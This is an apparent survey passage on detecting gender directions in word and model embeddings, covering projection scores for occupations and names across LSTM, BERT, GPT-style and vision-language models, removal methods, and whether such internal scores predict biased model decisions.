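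In another test with single words, the researchers trained classifiers to label words as female or male and then gave them 5,701 neutral words, such as "owner", "bidder" and "genius". Depending on the layer, the classifiers labeled 80% to 87% of these words male. Removing the gender directions reduced the figure to 72% in the last layer. Word endings may explain some of the tendency towards "male". Many English words for women have a marked ending, as in "baroness", so a classifier may treat a word without one as male.

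### When gender emerges in training

To study how a gender direction develops, van der Wal and colleagues saved copies of their small LSTM throughout training and examined its static input embeddings. A classifier identified the gender of about 85% of gendered words after one epoch (a full pass through the training text) and about 93% after three.

For roughly the first third of the first epoch, the coordinate with the most gender information kept changing. After that it stayed the same, and it gradually came to hold most of the gender information.

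Occupations developed gender associations at different speeds. "Nurse" became female-associated before "receptionist", perhaps because it occurs 783 times in the training text and "receptionist" only 66 times. Early in training, a word's frequency was the best predictor of its score. Later, the scores correlated more closely with the shares of women and men in each job, at about 0.4. Scores from a poorly trained model, or for rare occupations, may therefore partly reflect frequency.

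The researchers also checked whether these scores predict how the LSTM treats whole sentences. They measured whether sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" were more similar to versions that began "A man" or "A woman". At the end of training, the correlation between this measure and the scores in the starting vectors was about 0.6 across 54 occupations.

Removing gender from the starting vectors changed the sentence results, which is stronger evidence than the correlation that the two are connected. The researchers trained a gender classifier on the vectors, removed its direction from them, and repeated the process on what remained. The first removal sharply reduced female associations in the starting vectors but slightly strengthened male ones. In the sentence comparisons, it mainly reduced male associations, which the researchers could not fully explain. Further rounds reduced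 both male and female associations, and up to three rounds did little harm to the model's predictions.

*Is She Even Relevant?*, published in May 2026, extends this approach to BERT. The researchers trained their Dutch model from scratch and tested it throughout training, using last-layer vectors from nearly 10,000 occurrences of gendered words. A linear classifier, always tested on words it had not been trained on, began at chance, reached 68% accuracy after two epochs, and leveled off just above 92% after about 20.

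The Dutch model took many more epochs than the LSTM, mostly because its epochs were shorter. The LSTM read about 90 million words per epoch and the Dutch model about 21 million. In total, the LSTM needed roughly 270 million words and the Dutch model 420 million, without allowing for overlap between the Dutch training passages.

The two models also stored gender differently. In the LSTM, one coordinate was nearly as informative as all of them together. In the Dutch BERT, the best coordinate reached only 77% accuracy, and removing it barely changed the full classifier's accuracy. Zeroing a single coordinate would therefore do little to remove gender from this model.

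### Job titles in a Dutch BERT

The researchers then used the classifier's direction to score job titles in their 5,148 sentences, such as "De vrouw is een directeur" (the woman is a director). Dutch has many pairs of titles like "directeur" and "directrice". The unmarked form was historically male but now often refers to anyone, while the suffixed form refers only to women. The researchers counted a job as stereotypically female if more than half of its workers in the Netherlands are women, so "artist" counts as stereotypically male because 41% of artists there are women.

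Job titles fell on the side of zero that matched the stated gender in 82.5% of stereotypical pairings but only 43.7% of the others. For women in stereotypically male jobs, the match rate was 83% for suffixed titles and 9% for unmarked ones. For women in stereotypically female jobs, the rates were 97% and 60%.

These accuracies hide a clearer pattern. When the subject was a man with a stereotypically male job, 93% of titles fell on the male side, so 7% fell on the female side. Converting all the figures for unmarked titles in this way gives:

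| Unmarked job titles | On the female side when the subject is a man | On the female side when the subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female jobs | 60% | 60% |
| Stereotypically male jobs | 7% | 9% |

Changing the subject's gender hardly changed the share of job titles with positive or negative scores, while changing the type of job shifted it by about 50 percentage points. For unmarked titles, the sign of the score therefore gives almost no information about the gender stated in the sentence.

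The vectors may still reflect the stated gender even if swapping it doesn't change the sign of the score. The published score omits the classifier's intercept, so zero may be the wrong dividing line. For example, changing the subject from female to male could move every stereotypically male title clearly further from zero on the male side without changing any signs.

The 60% figures limit this objection but don't rule it out. If many stereotypically female jobs scored close to zero, even a small swap effect would move some of them across zero. But if about 60% of the titles scored far to one side of zero and 40% far to the other, a sizeable swap effect could leave both figures at 60%. Comparing each title's mean score after female and male subjects would show whether the subject's gender changes the scores, even if no title crosses zero.

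Even a method designed to have a zero point can have an imprecise one. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) learn a gender feature from gradients (the adjustments that training would make to a model's weights) and expect neutral words to score zero. In the base version of BERT, actual and expected values correlated at 0.96 for gendered examples, but at 0.71 when neutral examples were included.

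The high figures for suffixed titles are easier to explain. "Directrice" means a female director, so a score on the female side is correct. The direction may also partly reflect word endings. The classifier's training words include "koningin" (queen) and "barones" (baroness), whose endings also appear in the job titles "kokkin" (female cook) and "kunstenares" (female artist). The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these endings from that of stereotypes.

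Another way to check the direction is to replace the classifier with the difference between the female and male means. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) compared the two methods in BERT-style models for Spanish and French. They estimated the direction of grammatical gender from about 6,000 nouns for objects in each language. They then removed this direction and measured how much of the gender difference disappeared from other object nouns and how much remained in pairs such as "profesor" and "profesora".

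| Method | Gender difference removed from object nouns | Gender difference kept in occupation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 93% | 82% |
| Support vector machine | 77% | 80% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 44% | 87% |

The mean difference gave the best balance, while the support vector machine, the type of classifier used in the Dutch study, did worse on both measures. However, the printed formulas cannot have produced these figures, because they measure the remaining difference along the direction that has just been removed, where it is always zero. Elsewhere the paper describes measuring this difference along a separate direction for the gender of people, which would explain the results.

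Xiao and Li also compared ten fixed templates with natural sentences from Wikipedia. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that templates give the purest direction. With the unweighted mean difference, templates removed slightly more gender from object nouns in all six combinations of language and model, by one or two percentage points at most. On the score that combines both measures, templates did better in three combinations and natural sentences in the other three.

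## Results in GPT-style models

The first attempts to find a gender direction in a GPT-style model used GPT-2 and went less well than the work on static vectors. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, ran midpoint-centered PCA on GPT-2's token vectors with the ten pairs from the 2016 study and listed the 100 tokens furthest towards each end of the resulting direction. The female end held mostly words such as "actress", "pregnant" and "grandmother". The male end included "beard" and "chairman", but also "the", "in", "of", "and" and several punctuation marks. The list from GloVe vectors had far fewer tokens unrelated to gender.

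Word frequency may explain the odd results. "He" is more common than "she" in most text, so a direction that separates the two may also separate common words from rare ones, and "the" would then score as male. Liang and colleagues deleted these words from the list, but that does not correct the direction. They also tried to find the direction from whole contexts instead of single tokens, but those estimates varied more.

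*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) applied association tests to GPT and to two sizes of GPT-2. Some gender tests found significant stereotypical associations, and others found nonsignificant associations in the opposite direction. Tests on vectors for a single word in context often found bias that tests on whole-sentence vectors did not.

### A gender direction in four models from 2024

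An and colleagues give the fullest account of the method in newer models. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OLMo-7B is a base model, trained only to predict text, while the other three were also trained to follow instructions.

The researchers averaged each gendered word's vector over its 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, subtracted each of the nine pairs' midpoints from the two vectors in that pair, and ran PCA. Many different words come before "she" in natural sentences, so the averages don't depend on one opening, as they would with a few templates that all begin with the person. The researchers don't specify in the method section which layer they used, so anyone repeating the study would have to choose one.

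The first component explained 32% to 42% of the variance, depending on the model, well above the 11% expected if the variance were spread evenly across components. For comparison, the researchers ran PCA on Llama's embeddings of ten pairs of random words, such as "tree" and "jungle", and found that the explained variance declined much more gradually from one component to the next. This control uses real words, but only one set in one model, and the researchers did not match the words to the gendered terms in frequency or number of tokens.

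### Testing the direction on first names

An and colleagues then tested the direction on first names, a kind of word they had not used to find it. They put 470 names into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged each name's vectors. They then trained a classifier on 70% of the names to predict whether most people with a given name in US records are female, using either the full vector or only its projection score. They tested it on the remaining names and repeated this with five different splits.

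| Model | Full vector | First component | Second component | Average of the two components | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 64.0% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 63.3% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

In three of the four models, the first component alone did about as well as the whole vector or better. The second component and the random direction did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the first component is related to gender and not only to the nine pairs.

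In OLMo and Phi, the classifier trained on the full vector did worse than the one trained on the projection, probably because it overfit. It had 329 names to learn from and thousands of coordinates in which to find accidental patterns. The projection is computed from the vector, so it cannot contain more information. The full vector's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit, and a projection that exceeds it may still have lost some gender information. Even the best projection misclassified about a fifth of the names, some of which are close to evenly split between women and men.

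For Mistral, classification accuracy was about six percentage points lower with the projection than with the full vector, and a second type of classifier had a similar loss. Mistral's first component also stood out less from the second, so the researchers thought gender might lie along both. Averaging the two components reduced accuracy, but this is a poor test of the idea because the sign of each component in PCA is arbitrary. Adding the second component to the first is therefore as valid as subtracting it, and the two results point in different directions. Giving the classifier both scores as separate inputs would be a fairer test.

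The researchers used the first component for all four models. Names' scores on this component correlated strongly with the share of people with each name who are women. They also correlated with the probability the model assigned to "female" when prompted to say whether someone with that name is male or female.

### How an occupation changes a name's score

The next experiment measured how an occupation affects a name's vector. The prompt states that a person has a certain occupation, as in "Dakota is a nurse", then asks whether Dakota is male or female. The name's vector can reflect the occupation only in the question, because in the first sentence the occupation comes after the name. An and colleagues compared the projection scores of the two vectors for every name with each of 28 occupations.

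A name's score could also change just because the prompt repeats the name, so the researchers included a version with "person" in place of the occupation. If "Dakota" moves further towards female after "nurse" than after "person", the difference comes from the occupation.

The 28 occupations come from Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies, and the researchers measured each job's gender balance by the share of its biographies that are about women. That share is 90.9% for nurses and 21.1% for comedians. In all four models, jobs moved names towards the female or male end depending on which gender mostly held the job, and the models' answers changed in the same way. Ambiguous names moved most. OLMo-7B changed the gender it had assigned to strongly gendered names more often than the other models did.

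A careful guesser would show a similar pattern. Suppose half of the people with a certain name are women, and one of them is a comedian. If the name and the job are separate clues, and women and men are equally common overall, the chance that this person is a woman falls from 50% to 21%. For a name that is 98% female, the same clue lowers the chance only to 93%. The result shows that the direction responds to occupations in a sensible order, but not that the models exaggerate the gender difference between jobs. To test for exaggeration, a researcher could compare calculations like this one with the models' probabilities, but not with the projection scores, which aren't on a probability scale.

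The experiment also differs from Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment on static vectors because it scores "Dakota" near the word "nurse" rather than "nurse" itself. It therefore gives no average score for any occupation.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

An and colleagues then tested whether a name's score is related to biased decisions. For each occupation, they took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men, removed names and pronouns, and inserted each of the 470 names into every biography. Each model had to pick the person's occupation from the list of 28, for a total of 3,553,200 prompts per model. Because every name appeared in the same biographies, differences between names could not come from the rest of the text.

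For each occupation, the researchers calculated how often the model identified it correctly with each name, then correlated that rate with the share of women among people with the name. They called this correlation the bias coefficient. In Llama, it was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors, meaning the model identified dietitians correctly more often when they had feminine names and pastors more often when they had masculine ones. When only the name in one pastor's biography was changed, Llama classified the person as a pastor with the names Luis and Logan but as a journalist with Alejandra and Khadijah.

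For each occupation, the researchers calculated a second number, the internal coefficient, by correlating the names' projection scores on the gender direction with the average probability that the model gave to the correct occupation. They took each projection score from the last mention of the name in the prompt. They then compared the two coefficients across the 28 occupations.

| Model | Rank correlation between internal and bias coefficients |
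|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.90 |

The internal coefficient missed biased predictions for "nurse" and "journalist", and it indicated bias for "physician" and "accountant" that the predictions did not show. Part of the disagreement could arise because the coefficient reflects changes in probability, while the prediction measure reflects only changes in the model's answer. For example, if a feminine name lowers the probability of "physician" from 0.90 to 0.85 in every biography, the coefficient reflects the drop, but the model still answers "physician" each time. The coefficient can also miss bias when a name changes the answer in a few borderline biographies but hardly affects the average probability. An and colleagues conclude that using the internal scores to detect bias reliably remains difficult.

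The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because the internal coefficient depends only partly on the model's internals. It includes the model's probabilities for the correct occupation, which also determine whether the model identifies that occupation. Each coefficient also includes a measure of how feminine the name is, and the earlier test showed that the two measures, projection scores and percentages from US records, agree closely. Replacing the projection scores with those percentages would probably give high correlations too, without looking inside the model. A stricter test would take names with the same share of women and check whether those with higher projection scores get more predictions of "dietitian".

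Mistral's gender direction had the lowest accuracy on first names, but its correlation here was higher than Llama's. Four models are too few to conclude much from this, but a gender direction that passes the name test may still be a poor guide to decisions.

### Warmth and competence in twelve models

Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, placed gendered words and names on directions for two stereotypes from social psychology, that women are warm and that men are competent. This reversed the design of placing other words on a gender direction. They studied ten GPT-style models, with about 125 million to 8 billion parameters, and two BERT-style ones.

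To find the warmth direction, they averaged the vectors for words such as "friendliness" and "benevolent" and subtracted the average for words such as "unfriendly" and "evil". They found the competence direction in the same way and adjusted the scores for the overlap between the two directions. They then scored 100 female and 100 male first names in neutral sentences such as "This is [NAME]". This template suits GPT-style models because the name comes last, so its vector can reflect the whole sentence.

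All twelve models showed significant differences between female and male names. In general, female names scored higher on warmth and male names higher on competence. The exceptions were GPT-Neo, one of the smaller models, which associated competence with female names, and OLMo-1B, where the difference in competence was not significant. Tests with nine gendered nouns and pronouns for each gender gave results in a similar direction, but fewer were significant, and in the four Llama 3 models only warmth differed significantly.

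The researchers tested the directions on new words whose warmth or competence they knew from a dictionary. Most models did well, but GPT-Neo put only 33% of the competence words on the correct side of zero, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 71% when the researchers used the average score as the dividing line instead, so the problem was the zero point rather than the direction.

This design depends on the word lists for warmth and competence, rather than on a decision about which of the many differences between "she" and "he" are due to gender. It gives no score for "nurse" or "plumber". Its results support the more general claim that the vectors of many GPT-style models contain gender stereotypes.

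### Directions found from a model's own answers

In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, an earlier version of *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) found a gender direction without using gendered word pairs. They asked eight chat and instruction-following models which gender a given sentence describes. For each prompt, they subtracted the probability of male answers from that of female answers. They then computed the direction from the vectors at the last token, giving more weight to prompts with larger differences and using those with almost no difference as the neutral point.

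On new prompts, projections onto this direction correlated with the difference in probabilities at 0.85 to 0.98, depending on the model. Projections onto the ordinary mean difference between the two groups of prompts correlated at 0.69 to 0.96. In Llama-3.1-8B, which An and colleagues also studied, the correlations were 0.98 for this direction and 0.84 for the mean difference.

These correlations are higher than those for the biographies, but the task is much easier. Cyberey and colleagues read the vector just before the model answers "female" or "male", mostly in late layers. A direction that predicts the next word from there could reflect the answer more than any gender association of a word such as "nurse". Many of the sentences also state the person's gender, so a large difference in probabilities is often correct rather than biased.

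Unlike the biography test, the study includes an intervention. The researchers removed the component along the gender direction from every token's vector in one layer while the model was running. The typical size of the difference in probabilities fell from 0.65 in both models to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models therefore use the direction to answer the question, though Llama must also rely on information elsewhere.

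The zero point was wrong again when the researchers tested Qwen-1.8B on another task, filling in a missing pronoun in sentences about occupations. The projections still correlated with the model's preference for "she" over "he", at 0.82, but most of them were positive, even where the model preferred "he". As a result, removing the component corrected the male-leaning sentences too little. Subtracting the average vector of a third of the new sentences largely fixed this.

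The position of the gender cue in the prompt also matters. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on messages signed with a female or male name. A classifier identified the name's gender with at most 71.7% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for gender-associated features of the writing style, and the names did not affect the model's replies. The researchers suggest that the model represents the name's gender weakly. But they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, and in a GPT-style model a name at the end cannot affect the vectors of earlier tokens. Therefore, whatever the model had learned, most of the averaged vectors contained no information about the name.

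### Models that also process images

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* tracks gender associations through the layers of four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. It scores these associations using nearest neighbors instead of projection onto a gender direction. The models divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each. The researchers convert each patch's vector into a form they can compare with word vectors, then find its 20 nearest neighbors in a balanced list of female and male words. The patch's score is the average over these neighbors, counting each female word as +1 and each male word as −1. The image's score uses only the 5% of patches with the strongest associations.

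As with the neighbor test on ELMo, such a count can be extreme even when the gender component is small. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on images of visibly female and male people and applied it to the ambiguous images. The classifier's results had a correlation of 0.52 with the neighbor scores, so the two methods measure related but different things.

The images showed workers in 15 occupations, with no worker's gender visible. When forced to choose a gender, the models labelled hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of cases, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. For several mostly female occupations, the internal score leaned female in the middle layers, then fell sharply towards the final layers and sometimes became male, whereas male associations did not fade in this way.

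To test whether the middle-layer association affects the answer, the researchers removed a gender direction from the image vectors in layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B. They computed this direction as the difference between the average female and male word vectors. "Female" answers for nurses fell from 13 of 20 images (65%) to 6 (30%). In a second experiment, adding a female direction turned male answers into female ones, while adding a random vector of the same length did not.

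These findings do not carry over directly to text. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL-7B only the names of occupations, "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" became more strongly associated with women towards the last layer. A claim that gender associations weaken in the later layers in a text-only study would therefore need separate evidence.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Three of the four models An and colleagues studied were instruction-tuned, meaning they had received the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The exception, OLMo-7B, behaved somewhat differently with strongly gendered names. It also came from a different developer and was trained on different text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning.

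Comparing the base and tuned versions of the same model is more informative. In the image study, the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B showed the same pattern across layers as the tuned one, though its female associations declined less. Schuster and colleagues also found similar results in the two versions of Llama-3-8B. Their warmth direction classified new words correctly 79% of the time in both versions, and their competence direction did so 81% of the time in the base version and 82% in the tuned version.

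Evidence from models' outputs is similar for differences between occupations, but not for the overall gender lean. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that tuning reduced bias somewhat, but that the biases of base models and their tuned versions correlated at more than 0.98. Correlation ignores overall changes in size, so this means the pattern of bias stayed almost the same. Gadhia and colleagues found that later training made OLMo 3 write about more female characters. In nearly all of the 84 occupations they compared with US labor figures, the base model's share of women was already higher than the workforce's, so later training strengthened an existing tendency.

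None of these comparisons measures whether tuning rotates the gender direction. A researcher could check by computing the direction at each layer of the base and tuned versions of a model and taking the cosine between the two directions. The tuned version starts from the base model's parameters, so the coordinates of the two versions should be comparable. A cosine near 1 would mean that a direction found in one version could be used in the other.

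### Which models researchers have measured

| Study | Models | Parameters | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Four, from 2024 | 3.8 to 8 billion | First names |
| Schuster and colleagues | Ten GPT-style, from 2019 to 2024 | About 125 million to 8 billion | Names and gendered terms, on stereotype directions |
| Cyberey and colleagues | Eight, from 2023 and 2024 | 1.8 to 13 billion | Whole prompts |
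| *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* | Four, from 2024 and 2025 | About 7 to 8 billion | Patches of images |

The largest model in the table, Llama-2-13B, dates from 2023. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) used a slightly newer model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 from 2025, but to rewrite biased sentences rather than measure bias. It computed a PCA direction in the model and added it to the model's vectors. The researchers classified all 47 outputs they examined as some type of failure. For example, the model rewrote "Boys are careless" as "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility", which is still an insult but no longer singles out boys.

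The results cover only small open models, and larger or newer ones may differ. An and colleagues say they used small models because their computing resources were limited. Most of the computation went to the biographies. Finding the gender direction took 18 words in 6,000 contexts each, or 108,000 sentences per model, about 3% of the number of biography prompts. Repeating only that step on a much larger open model would take comparatively little computation.

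## Testing whether the scores reflect biased behaviour

A gender direction that separates new female words from new male ones can still be a poor predictor of how a model treats women and men. Anyone who relies on projection scores should therefore also check whether the direction contains all the gender information in the vectors, whether the scores predict the model's behaviour, and whether changing the direction changes the model's output.

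### Gender information outside the direction

The correction that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed gives every neutral word a score of exactly zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that a clustering algorithm applied to the corrected vectors still sorted 1,000 strongly associated words into their original female and male groups with 92.5% accuracy. Basta and colleagues later compared this figure with ELMo's.

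The reason is that removing g hardly changes how similar most neutral words are to one another. For two words v and w, the dot product changes from v · w to

v · w − (v · g)(w · g)

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.60 and projection scores of 0.3 each. Removing the gender direction reduces their dot product to 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51, and rescaling both vectors to length 1 brings their cosine to 0.56. Both words now score zero but are almost as close as before. "Nurse" still has neighbors such as "receptionist" and "caregiver", which leaned towards "woman" before the removal.

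The correlation for occupations fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 on the neighbor test that Basta and colleagues later used. Female names also stayed closer to words about family and the arts, and male names to words about careers and mathematics. A second correction trains GloVe to concentrate gender in one coordinate and then drops that coordinate. After this correction, a classifier could still identify the original gender association of 96.5% of words, compared with 88.9% after the 2016 correction.

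A score of zero means only that a word has no component along one particular direction. Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé-screening program could still learn to favor men by picking up on words that typically appear in men's résumés.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removes more than one direction from GloVe vectors for 7,500 female-associated, 7,500 male-associated and 7,500 neutral words. Each round trains a linear classifier to tell the groups apart, then removes from every vector the directions that the classifier used. After 35 rounds, a new linear classifier's accuracy at separating female-associated from male-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, about the same as guessing. But a small neural network, which can combine coordinates in nonlinear ways, still reached 85.0%. The correlation between occupations' original scores and their neighbors'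 was still 0.73, compared with 0.85 at the start.

Removing hand-picked directions hid gender less well than removing learned ones. Ten rounds of the procedure reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the differences between the 2016 study's ten word pairs left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) casts doubt on this, because removing only the difference between the group means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did. A classifier's direction can differ from the direction of the mean difference, so removing it can leave part of that difference for the next classifier to find. The procedure may therefore need many rounds because it is inefficient, rather than because there are many separate kinds of gender information.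 The single removal also changed the words' nearest neighbors less, although the 35 rounds gave better results on WEAT.

One reasonable objection to all these experiments is that a classifier could recover the labels by recognizing topics such as clothing and sport, which any useful set of word vectors must represent. The labels come from the words' original projection scores, so "female" here describes words such as "bra" and "sew", and "male" describes words such as "rookie" and "teammates". Ravfogel and colleagues make a similar point about "chemist", whose neighbors may still lean male simply because they are other scientific words. Recovering the labels proves that a vector with a zero score isn't necessarily neutral, but it doesn't prove that the remaining information is a stereotype or that any program would use it.

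In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (June 2026), Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi ran PCA on the differences between gendered word pairs in three sets of static vectors, GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They then removed the components individually and cumulatively. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. Removing the first component took direct bias almost to zero in all three sets, while removing any other component on its own hardly affected it. As they removed more components, WEAT scores fell more slowly than direct bias and sometimes rose again, and the words' nearest neighbors changed more and more.

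As with the 2016 correction, the procedure guaranteed that direct bias would fall. The WEAT result is more informative because it was not guaranteed. However, the plots use normalized values, so they show how the association changed but not how much remained.

### From vectors to decisions

Researchers call a measure intrinsic (internal) if it uses only a model's vectors, and extrinsic (behavioural) if it uses the decisions or text that a system produces.

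After analyzing ELMo, Zhao and colleagues gave its vectors to a coreference system, which works out which words refer to the same person, and tested the system on a set of sentences called WinoBias. One example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she", but only "he" fits the stereotype. A system without gender bias should do equally well on both versions. The F1 scores below combine the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds. They come from sentences in which only the meaning shows whom the pronoun refers to.

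| Coreference system | Stereotypical sentences | Anti-stereotypical sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe only | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| GloVe and ELMo | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| GloVe and ELMo, with GloVe corrected | 72.6 | 57.8 | 14.3 |
| GloVe and ELMo, with GloVe corrected and ELMo vectors averaged over both versions | 71.7 | 60.6 | 11.1 |
| GloVe and ELMo, retrained with gender-swapped text | 65.9 | 64.9 | 1.0 |

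The gap of 29.6 points is large, but the results show a gap only three points smaller in a similar system based on GloVe. The paper's introduction describes the disparity as nearly 30% higher than in the GloVe system. The two systems also differ in design, so even the three-point difference may not come from ELMo. When the sentence's grammar showed whom the pronoun referred to, the gap was smaller with ELMo (7.1) than without it (13.5).

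For the third row, the researchers replaced the GloVe vectors with vectors corrected by the 2016 method, and the gap roughly halved (the printed figure is 14.3 points, but the two scores differ by 14.8). For the fourth, they also ran ELMo on the original sentence and its gender-swapped copy and averaged the vectors. Averaging removes ELMo's swap effect completely but doesn't change each occupation's average score. The gap fell only slightly further, to 11.1 points. The system could presumably still distinguish "he" from "she" by their GloVe vectors and match them with the occupations' remaining associations.

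The last row matters most for interpreting projection scores. Zhao and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the sentences to the coreference system's training text and left ELMo unchanged. Every projection score therefore stayed the same, but the gap fell from 29.6 to 1.0. A system with the same vectors can be strongly biased or nearly unbiased, depending on how it has learned to use them.

### Correlations across many models

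Scores might still predict behaviour on average. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this with hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. Their internal measure, WEAT, is closely related to the projection score. For vectors of length 1, WEAT scores a word by projecting it onto the difference between the means of the two gendered groups and multiplying the result by the length of that difference.

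The researchers made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less biased, either by dropping stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving chosen words closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. They then trained a coreference system or a hate speech detector on each version and measured how much better it did for one group than for another. The hate speech tests covered English and Spanish.

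The only clear positive correlation was a moderate one, for word2vec on the coreference task. FastText showed none on that task, and the hate speech results had no consistent pattern. Even before any adjustment, the English detector using fastText was 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while the one using word2vec was 4 points less precise.

However, the two tests in this comparison measured different biases. The WEAT lists covered careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts, while WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with words taken from the behavioral tests and produced 45 sets of vectors with different levels of bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations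 for gender bias across both kinds of vectors.

| Words used for WEAT | Correlation with coreference gap | Correlation with hate speech gap |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the behavioral test | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

For coreference, matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to strong, and this time fastText showed the same pattern as word2vec. The scores still did not predict bias in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a detector has to judge a whole tweet, which may contain a hateful word without being hateful, whereas WinoBias depends directly on how the system links a pronoun with an occupation.

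The contrast between the two rows may exaggerate the benefit of matching. For the occupation measurements, Katô and Miyao had adjusted the vectors using an expanded list of those occupations, but for the standard lists they had used words about careers, mathematics and the arts. The latter adjustment may have changed the occupations' associations very little, which would leave little variation in the coreference gap to predict. Even with a strong correlation, a score of zero doesn't rule out biased behaviour, since vectors with a WEAT score of 0 still produced a coreference gap of about 10 points.

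### The same question for contextual models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared internal and behavioral measures of bias in 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. One internal measure was a version of WEAT for contextual embeddings. The behavioral measures included how often a toxicity detector built on the model wrongly flagged text that mentioned a group, and how toxic or negative the model's text about that group was. For gender, the correlations between this version of WEAT and four behavioral measures ranged from −0.12 to 0.21.

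The researchers then replaced the test's pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones. The correlation between the test's scores and toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but the correlations with the two toxicity detectors were only 0.04 and 0.17. Matching the test's words to the behaviour helped here too, though much less consistently than in Katô and Miyao's coreference test.

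This is weak evidence that internal measures fail in general. Several models were unsuitable for generating text, so the comparisons that required it included at most 12 models. With 12 models, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.57 to 0.57. Cao and colleagues also calculated the variance of each measure across groups, so a model that associates women with toxicity can get the same score as one that associates men with it. None of these tests concerned occupations.

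In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) trained five BERT-style models to identify people's occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies, then compared the gender gaps in the results with several internal measures of bias. One association test that uses the target word's vector correlated strongly with the gaps, and other measures correlated less strongly. Most of the correlations were negative, which the researchers say they expected because a larger gap means more bias. That explanation works only for internal measures that fall as bias rises. With five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the ranking of the measures is very uncertain.

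Their comparison of the internal measures with one another used more data. They drew 20 random sets of ten female-dominated occupations and 20 of ten male-dominated ones, and checked whether different templates ranked the sets in the same order. With BERT's classification token, even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slightly negative correlation, although they contain the same words. The target word's own vector gave more consistent results, which supports using the vector for "nurse" instead of one for the whole sentence. The inconsistency between templates also means that some failures to predict behaviour may be due to unreliable internal measures rather than a real lack of connection between vectors and behaviour.

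Using the same sentences for both measures can create the opposite problem, an inflated correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an internal measure that had correlated strongly with behaviour when both were calculated on the same dataset. When the internal measure was calculated on WinoBias instead, the shared variation fell to 2.5% (r² = 0.025), so part of the original agreement may have come from peculiarities of the dataset. A convincing test would use the same occupations for the projection scores and the decisions, but in different sentences.

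Later evidence has not settled whether the scores reflect biased behaviour. An and colleagues found correlations of 0.61 to 0.90 across occupations, but their internal coefficient included the model's own probabilities. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its literature review that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context. On that view, a projection score for "nurse" might predict how a model resolves a pronoun after "nurse" but not how it ranks applicants for a nursing job, so each use of the score needs its own test.

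### DensRay and the he–she gap in BERT

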